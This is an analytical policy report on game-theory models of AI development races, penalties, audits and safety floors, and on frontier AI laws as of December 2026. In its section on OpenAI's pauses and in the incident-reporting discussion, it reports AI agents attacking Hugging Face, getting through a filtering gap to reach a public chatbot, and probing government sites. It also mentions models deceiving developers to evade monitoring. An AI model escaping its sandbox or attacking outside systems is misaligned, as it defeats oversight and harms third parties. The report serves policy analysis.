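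A better remedy was to let users see a regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI when that record was bad. The regulator's funding then depended on its work, and safe development could last if enforcement was cheap. This worked when enforcement cost 0.5 and adoption brought the regulator 4, but not when enforcement cost 5, because the regulator then spent more than it received.

These assumptions suit a private audit firm better than a government agency, whose budget does not usually depend on how many people adopt AI. Officials may also care about doing their job. But the cost of enforcement is a problem for any AI regulator. Alalawi and colleagues point out that testing frontier models takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, and that public bodies must compete with the developers for both.

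*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews a related puzzle from older research on inspection, in which a larger penalty does not reduce cheating. Suppose that inspections are costly but always reveal a violation, and that the gain from cheating is 1. If the penalty is 2, a company is indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspector comes half the time. If the penalty is 4, it is indifferent when the inspector comes a quarter of the time. In equilibrium, the inspector responds to the larger penalty by coming less often, and companies cheat as often as before, because their rate of cheating depends on the inspector's costs and benefits from inspecting, not on the penalty.

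In laboratory experiments, higher penalties led inspectors to inspect less, as expected, but potential offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A government can also avoid much of the problem by committing to a fixed rate of inspection. Evaluators who work inside a company all year, for example, don't have to decide whether each visit is worthwhile, though they may become too friendly with the people they are watching.

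### When a sanction does more harm than good

The formula gives the penalty that would stop a race, but stopping it is not always an improvement. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who must complete a number of steps to win a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have won. They also lose their income for any step in which they are caught. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, and some are safe only as long as their rival is.

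When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends mainly on how many times faster unsafe developers move (s) and their probability of losing the prize (p). Two safe developers share the prize at the normal pace. Two unsafe ones reach it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so on average they earn s(1 − p) times as much per step. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

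If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two, developers race although they would all do better if nobody did, so sanctions help. Above 78%, they are careful without sanctions. Below 33%, they earn more on average when everybody races than when nobody does, so a rule that stopped racing would make them poorer. With more competitors, the range in which sanctions help grows, because a single reckless company can take the prize from the others. When the prize is far off, developers can be more careful than is good for them, and closer monitoring can then reduce what they earn.

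The result for low risks is easy to misuse because welfare in this model means the developers' own average earnings, and nobody outside the race is hurt when things go wrong. Han and colleagues also tried a version with shared harm, but only the competitors shared it. When only developers' earnings count, a 10% risk of disaster would justify racing whenever cutting corners made a company more than about 11% faster, a trade-off few people outside the companies would accept. The model also treats a prize that comes 50% sooner as worth 50% more, which may be reasonable for a series of products but not for a single race to superintelligence.

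Being found out makes little difference in the short race because the developer loses too little income. In the main example, the income at stake in each step is 4, while the prize of 10,000, spread over 100 steps, is worth 100 per step. In a follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), developers could punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down. This reduced unsafe behaviour even when the punishment was fairly inefficient. However, very efficient punishment also stopped fast development where the risk was low.

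### A floor under the wrong company

A minimum safety standard can fail because it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The generalist sets the model's initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

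In the worked example, suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875. If a law then requires only the specialist to bring the product's safety to 0.49, the generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the whole difference or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a tiny profit. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

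With the same figures, a somewhat weaker floor of 0.38 would do more damage, reducing safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 would have no effect, because the generalist would earn more by investing as before.

Safety floors for both companies can work much better. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company makes 0.25, more than it made without regulation. Each gains from the other's effort but cannot rely on it unless the law requires it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

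*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no such backfiring. In its model, several specialists compete with each other and bargain with the provider over its fees, and the cost of accidents falls as the companies add more safety data. A minimum standard for either the provider or the specialists then increases investment in safety, though a strict one reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the earlier result to that model's simplified costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. Regulation therefore does not always backfire, though it is worth checking whether a particular rule would.

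Neither model describes a race between frontier developers, because each has only one upstream company. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. Both are still relevant to which companies a law should cover. A law that regulated only the businesses that use frontier models might let the frontier developers do less about safety, and a minimum safety standard for the developers themselves would prevent this.

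### Herders who police themselves

Ostrom disagreed with writers who, following Hobbes, thought that only an outside power could save a shared resource. She thought they had confused people in general with the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who cannot change the rules because they are in jail. Herders can talk to each other and make new rules.

In her alternative game, the two herders can negotiate a contract before they put any animals on the meadow, and pay somebody to enforce it. They will agree to share the meadow equally as long as enforcement costs each of them less than 10, the difference between each herder's payoff under joint restraint and under joint overgrazing. Either can refuse bad terms, which leaves both with 0 instead of the −1.4 that a clumsy regulator might give them. They also know the meadow better than a distant official does, and each has a reason to report the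 other.

Her best-known example comes from Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where about 100 fishers were fighting over the good spots in the early 1970s. After more than a decade of trial and error, they were drawing lots each September for named sites. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, and then one site west, so that everyone had the same chance at the migrating fish. A cheat who went to a good spot would find its rightful user already there. The fishers settled the few violations in the local coffeehouse.

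In medieval Castellón, Spain, guards patrolled the canals to catch farmers who took water out of turn, and the farmers watched both the guards and each other. Ostrom estimated from surviving books of fines that there were about 200 recorded thefts a year out of some 25,000 opportunities, a rate of 0.8%. The guards must have missed some, but she thought that even four times this rate would be remarkably low. The fines were only a few pennies, which cannot have deterred a farmer whose crop was dying, so shame in front of the neighbours probably prevented much of the theft. The official in charge kept two thirds of each fine and the accuser got the rest, so enforcement paid, as it did in Alalawi and colleagues' model with rewards.

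Many groups fail to do this. Ostrom thought people were likely to stay trapped if they could not communicate, had no way to build trust or did not expect to share a future. Powerful members who profit from the existing situation may block new rules, outside authorities may forbid them, and conditions may change too fast for people to adapt. The arrangements that lasted usually had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions and that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small.

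Frontier developers meet some of these conditions. They are few, they can talk to each other, and their researchers can judge a rival's work better than most officials can. But they can't watch each other's training runs the way fishers can watch each other's boats. They also may not have the decade that the fishers of Alanya needed to work out their rules. A company that expects the winner to stay ahead permanently doesn't expect to share much of a future with its rivals. Antitrust law may also forbid the agreement.

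Self-government can also involve the state. The fishers of Alanya deposited their signed list of sites with the mayor and the local police every year, and a national law gave cooperatives like theirs a say in local arrangements. A government could similarly enforce promises that AI developers make to each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds such promises to the model of the race and punishes only the developers who break them. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour where racing hurts the developers, without stopping useful speed where the risk is low. This is plausibly because developers gain little from such promises when racing benefits them all.

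However, the developers would choose what to promise. If they agreed on too weak a standard, they might do most of the damage to other people, whereas herders who agree on too large a herd ruin their own meadow. The government would therefore have to judge the terms itself before enforcing them.

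## How much more does a common rule achieve than one company's restraint?

A company that slows down alone reduces its own share of the danger but may lose the market to its rivals. A common rule binds those rivals too, so no company loses its market position by slowing down. Most estimates of this difference come from mathematical models.

### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models build on it. Each team has a capability equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

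A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are almost equally able, so whoever skips the most precautions wins.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams, the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when es/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level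 of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

If every team can see how capable the others are, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second-place team. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it takes great risks when its lead is small. With the same figures, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to what they later learn about a rival.

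More teams do not always make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and when there are many teams, a weak one seldom wins. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This exception requires rivals to know little about each other, which is unlikely among companies that sell their models to the public.

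Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, applied this to a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and µ = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 83%. If the winner has to give half the prize to causes that both companies value at 80% of a win, losing is less bad for the other company, and the chance falls to 70%. The pledge would take effect only once every competitor had signed it, so no company would risk being the only one bound. But somebody would still have to enforce it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings.

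### Racing towards something they fear

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes to speed. This makes sense if a company benefits from its own safety work mainly when it wins, because a company with many rivals will probably lose.

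When there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a company if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe is worth −200 to it whoever causes it, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The expected value of reaching AGI first is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival gets there first, the company gains nothing and faces the same risk, so its expected value is −0.4 × 200 = −80. The company races because −20 is better than −80, although it would be better off if nobody raced.

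A company in this position can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that such requests need not come purely from public spirit, because common limits relieve companies of the pressure to keep pace. That is a good answer to the complaint that people who really feared AI would stop building it, but it does not show that any particular company is sincere. A better test would be whether the company supports a rule that would take away its own lead.

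Other models differ on how competition affects risk. In a 2025 model by Polborn, one of the same three economists, the second competitor creates the danger and further competitors reduce recklessness. In the bleaker model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe deters no one, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. Given this disagreement, a regulator would be unwise to merge or break up companies based on one model.

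### Making compute dearer

A government could also slow companies down by limiting their resources, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that this can make AGI less safe. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, more resources can also make AGI safer, because the companies spend part of them on safety, but in a crowded race more resources make it more dangerous.

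*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of compute affects safety. In its model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and better systems are harder to make safe. Suppose that quadrupling the compute spent on performance doubles performance, and that quadrupling the compute spent on safety doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster if performance stays the same. If doubling performance cuts those odds to a quarter of their previous level, a company that quadruples both kinds of spending halves its odds of avoiding a disaster, so more expensive compute helps. If doubling performance cuts the odds by only 30%, the same expansion raises them by about 40%, so more expensive compute makes things worse. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for frontier models.

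Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidising compute for one developer. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may do harm. Backing a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but backing one that is only somewhat more careful often makes disaster more likely. A government would therefore have to know how much more careful its chosen developer was, and every candidate would have a reason to exaggerate its own caution.

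### The price of one month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) directly compares a race with a common rule. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its compute for research that makes its models more capable. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

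Each company's research adds to the danger, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Delay helps because it allows more time for safety research. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. But delay also means living longer with models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month, V.

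Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up over months and companies. A small hazard is almost equal to the probability of catastrophe, so a hazard of 0.01 means about a 1% chance. For a larger hazard H, the probability is 1 − e^(−H), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A hazard of 1.39 means about a 75% chance.

Suppose a common rule delays all three companies by a month. Each gets its money a month later, which costs it 0.25% at an interest rate of 3% a year. No company's chance of becoming the market leader changes, because all three wait equally long. The companies as a group should therefore accept the delay if V is at least 0.25%.

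A company that waits alone loses the same 0.25% in interest and also falls behind. In the model, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the market from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Winning is worth three times as much as the rest of the company. If the rest is worth 1, the company's expected value is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. The lower chance of winning reduces that by about 3 × 0.0167 = 0.05, or 2.5%. With the interest included, waiting alone for a month costs the company 2.75%.

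In return, the company gets only the reduction in danger from its own research, which is a third of the industry's. If a month's delay by everyone is worth V, a month's delay by one company is worth V/3. The company accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V has to be at least 8.25% (Gan rounds this to 8.3%), which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

With N companies, a monthly interest rate r and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, a racing company's hurdle is

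Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

while the hurdle under a common rule is just r. Here κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets it at 0.075, which means that a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize. With r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so most of the hurdle comes from the fear of losing the prize.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

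The gap between the hurdles produces very different speeds.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four or five companies race** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three companies race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Two companies race** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three companies, but speed does not help to win the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
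| **Common rule, at most a year's delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row almost stops capability research, but AI still advances because each company's compute doubles every six months. Gan chose this rule to maximise the companies' joint payoff, without counting harm to anyone else or the benefits customers would miss. It is hard to imagine a legislature going that far. The row above is closer to what people in the industry have asked for, since Amodei wanted an extra year or two. A year's delay for everyone lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, to 47%, which is still terrible.

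A penalty could make each company take into account all the danger that its research adds for its rivals, as a perfect liability rule might. If the companies still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%, which is much lower than 75% but still well above the chance under the common rule. Removing the prize for speed lowers the risk more, although no government has an obvious way to do it.

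### When one company slows down

Gan then held one company to the common rule's pace and let its two rivals respond. They slowed down too, from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. Milder restraint gives a similar share.

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' response | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three slow |
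|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Most of the benefit in the first row comes from the company's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of three sources of danger would almost have disappeared. A company that stops alone therefore does some good whatever its rivals do, but its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred.

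Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful, expecting rivals to slow down when a company credibly committed to safety. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small step depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times as much as the rest of a company, and speed up if it is worth less than that. In the main scenario it is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals at first do nothing. With four companies, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times as much for rivals to slow down.

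Gan's payoff formula implies that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold. If a company without the prize is worth 1, each can expect about 0.5 when all three race and 1.6 when all three follow the common rule. If two follow it and the third races at full speed, the third gets about 2.2. The chance of catastrophe would then rise from 6% to about 39%, so a rule that missed one frontier developer would lose about half its effect.

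### Why audits leave the race going

Suppose a safety floor, enforced by auditors, made every company in the model spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The companies would then put all the rest into capability research, leaving none to serve customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on speed, it would fall to 4%.

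The audits reduce the danger of going fast, so the companies go faster. Gan found the same response when safety research became more productive. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their speed, but because they accelerate, it falls only to 66%. Even so, the audits in this example do slightly more good than one company's near-total restraint. Gan applies the argument to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. The model leaves out the quality of the audits and the possibility that they delay a release.

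In theory, publishing everything could replace a common rule. If every company released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would share the danger of each advance. They would then slow to the common rule's pace on their own. In practice, companies would publish late or keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. Armstrong and colleagues worried about a different kind of transparency, in which teams learned how capable their rivals were but did not get their technology.

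### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the figures a scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the importance of a head start to produce that split. The 8.3% hurdle follows from the assumed race, so it cannot be evidence for it. The results for the common rule do not depend on the importance given to a head start.

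These results do depend on the level of danger. If a full-speed race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to 4%, and the racing hurdle is 1.7%, about seven times the common hurdle. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, though not for a full-speed race in particular. If the chance in a full-speed race is below about 12%, no value for the prize reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would make companies race faster than assumed even with no prize for coming first.

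The outcome of the race depends heavily on how much a head start matters. If it matters half as much, three companies take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. If it matters twice as much, they take 15 months and the chance is 81%. The length of the takeoff period makes less difference to the comparison. When Gan doubled it to 36 months and refitted the model, the common rule still cut the risk from 75% to 4%.

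The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. In the model, safety research adds to knowledge at a steady rate, and whatever people learn about today's AI systems keeps protecting them from later ones. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would only mean more months of exposure, and neither a racing company nor a common rule would slow development. Someone who thinks researchers can learn little about dangerous AI systems before those systems exist should expect much less from a pace rule than Gan does. The model also has no foreign companies, and its companies cannot change speed halfway through when they see a rival pull ahead.

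### How people behave when they fall behind

Real people may not calculate like the companies in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people played a simple race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

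The data did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

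Falling behind had a weaker effect than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect went the other way.

The copying is the more useful finding for companies because it suggests that one company's caution can make its rivals somewhat more cautious, as in Gan's main scenario. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, so nobody could lose everything because of someone else's carelessness.

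### A company that did stop

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, though no common rule required it. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It did so partly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and partly because there was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

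OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. These were real sacrifices for a company in a race. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring takes about a fifth as much compute as the activity it covers.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected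 to have to pause again as AI develops. OpenAI later said that training resumed on 1 October.

Both pauses are compatible with Gan's model. At 2.75% a month, pausing alone for two weeks would cost a company about 1.4% of its expected earnings. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by more than 1.4%, and closing a hole that lets agents reach the internet might well do so. Once the company has closed the hole, another month of pausing adds less safety but costs just as much. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to stop for a specific repair and still be unwilling to wait a year for safety research to catch up.

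## Do the laws now in force restrain the race?

No law required OpenAI to pause in August or September 2026 or governed when it could resume. But governments have begun to regulate frontier developers, and the table lists the main rules as of December 2026. All of them set minimum safety standards rather than limiting the pace of development.

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
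|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; register with the state | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
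| **Illinois SB 315** (in stages from January 2027) | The same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Attorney general; the state's emergency agency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **EU AI Act** | Developers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties start at 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
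| **China's Interim Measures** (since August 2023) | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Control content; pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

### How the state laws came to look alike

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He signed a milder successor in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final version to 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July with a law that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law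 to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill met little opposition, with votes of 52 to 5 in the state's Senate and 110 to 0 in its House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The state laws that passed are milder than the bills first proposed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and no later state law has copied that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the toughest state bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included an audit duty that was later dropped. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York made a similar cut, so that a first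 violation can cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

SB 53's preamble, which the archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature objected that some of them reported too little and too unevenly. The law therefore changed little for developers that already had thorough frameworks, and it matters more for companies that had disclosed too little.

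### A floor that each company sets for itself

A framework under SB 53 must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using a model internally. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes control.

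The law does not set a minimum standard for companies' frameworks. A company could promise either two weeks or two months of testing before each release and comply by keeping its promise. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe their methods "in detail", which should at least make a thin framework easier to spot.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so it cannot legally skip a test it has promised to run, though the penalty is small. But the company can change the framework on its own, and it has 30 days to publish a materially altered version with a justification. A developer that felt a rival gaining on it in March could legally lower its standard that month and tell the public in April.

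Even so, a company can now bind itself if it wants to. If its framework said it would stop training any model that reached a certain level of danger, it would owe California a penalty if it kept training one. If it weakened or dropped that commitment, its rivals would learn of the change within about a month. The White House Accord, described below, has no penalties, but a developer that copied the Accord's promises into its framework would make them enforceable in California.

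The laws are weakest before a developer releases a model. A developer does not have to publish a report on a new model until it makes the model available to outsiders. For models in internal use, a large developer only has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 were worried about AI that automates AI research, and that work would happen on internal models. An official might learn of it a few months late, and competitors would not learn of it from the summaries, which are confidential.

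The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures somebody, and so does any harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would therefore often not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face may have been such a case. According to the California Assembly's analysis, these incidents are left out because amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

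### Who checks?

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, is the most serious attempt to check whether companies keep their commitments. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

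In the formula for deterrence, F(y − x) > G, an audit raises y, the chance that a regulator catches a company that cuts safety work. It may also lower x, the chance of punishing a careful company, because an auditor who has read the test results is less likely to mistake bad luck for negligence. But the law requires the auditor to check only whether the company complied with its duties, including its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework and tidy records could pass every year.

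The first compulsory audit will begin only after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

Employees may notice violations sooner. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. SB 315 also protects whistleblowers, but New York's legislators removed such protections from the RAISE Act. CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity.

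New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement consists of names, addresses, major owners and contact details, so an official has no grounds for refusing it because a model seems dangerous. In Illinois, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

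The laws in all three states place almost no restraint on developers with low revenue. Any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but the main fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would owe no such fine for failing to report an incident. Such a company seemed the hardest to deter earlier in this report, because it has so little to lose if its gamble fails. California's legislators reasonably wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor measure of how close a company is to the frontier.

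### What a million dollars buys

These fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17.5 hours of sales. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of sales.

It is more informative to compare a fine with the value of the time a company saves by skipping a safety step. In Gan's model, a company that waits alone for a month loses 2.75% of its expected value. For a developer worth $400 billion, that is $11 billion a month, or about $370 million a day. Even if a regulator caught every violation and never punished a careful company, a $1 million fine would stop this developer from skipping a safety step only if the step took less than about four minutes.

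Cutting the fines to a tenth of their original size weakened the restraint on the race less than it might seem, because even the original fine of $10 million would have equaled only about 40 minutes of spending on AI.

The attorney general could charge a company with many violations at once. SB 53 limits the penalty "per violation" and does not define how to count violations, so a prosecutor might argue that each missing document or broken promise is separate. But the state would have to prove about 370 violations to offset one day's advantage in this example, or about 740 if the company thought it had an even chance of avoiding the penalties.

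The fines make more sense as a penalty for not publishing. Writing a framework and posting it online costs a large developer very little, so even a small fine, along with the embarrassment, should be enough to make it comply. Lying may cost a company more than the statute's fines. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and investors could also sue a publicly traded company over the same statement.

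### Larger fines in Europe, earlier control in China

The EU AI Act covers more models than American law does. It imposes basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on providers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations, and stricter duties from 10^25. The Commission's AI Office can also designate a smaller model for the stricter duties if it poses a systemic risk. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold of 10^26 and around fifteen more above 10^25. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so both counts are probably too low.

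The Act's four main duties for the largest models are evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It states them broadly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The code calls for outside evaluators unless a company's model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Under the code, a company must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much harder to leave out of a European report than a Californian one.

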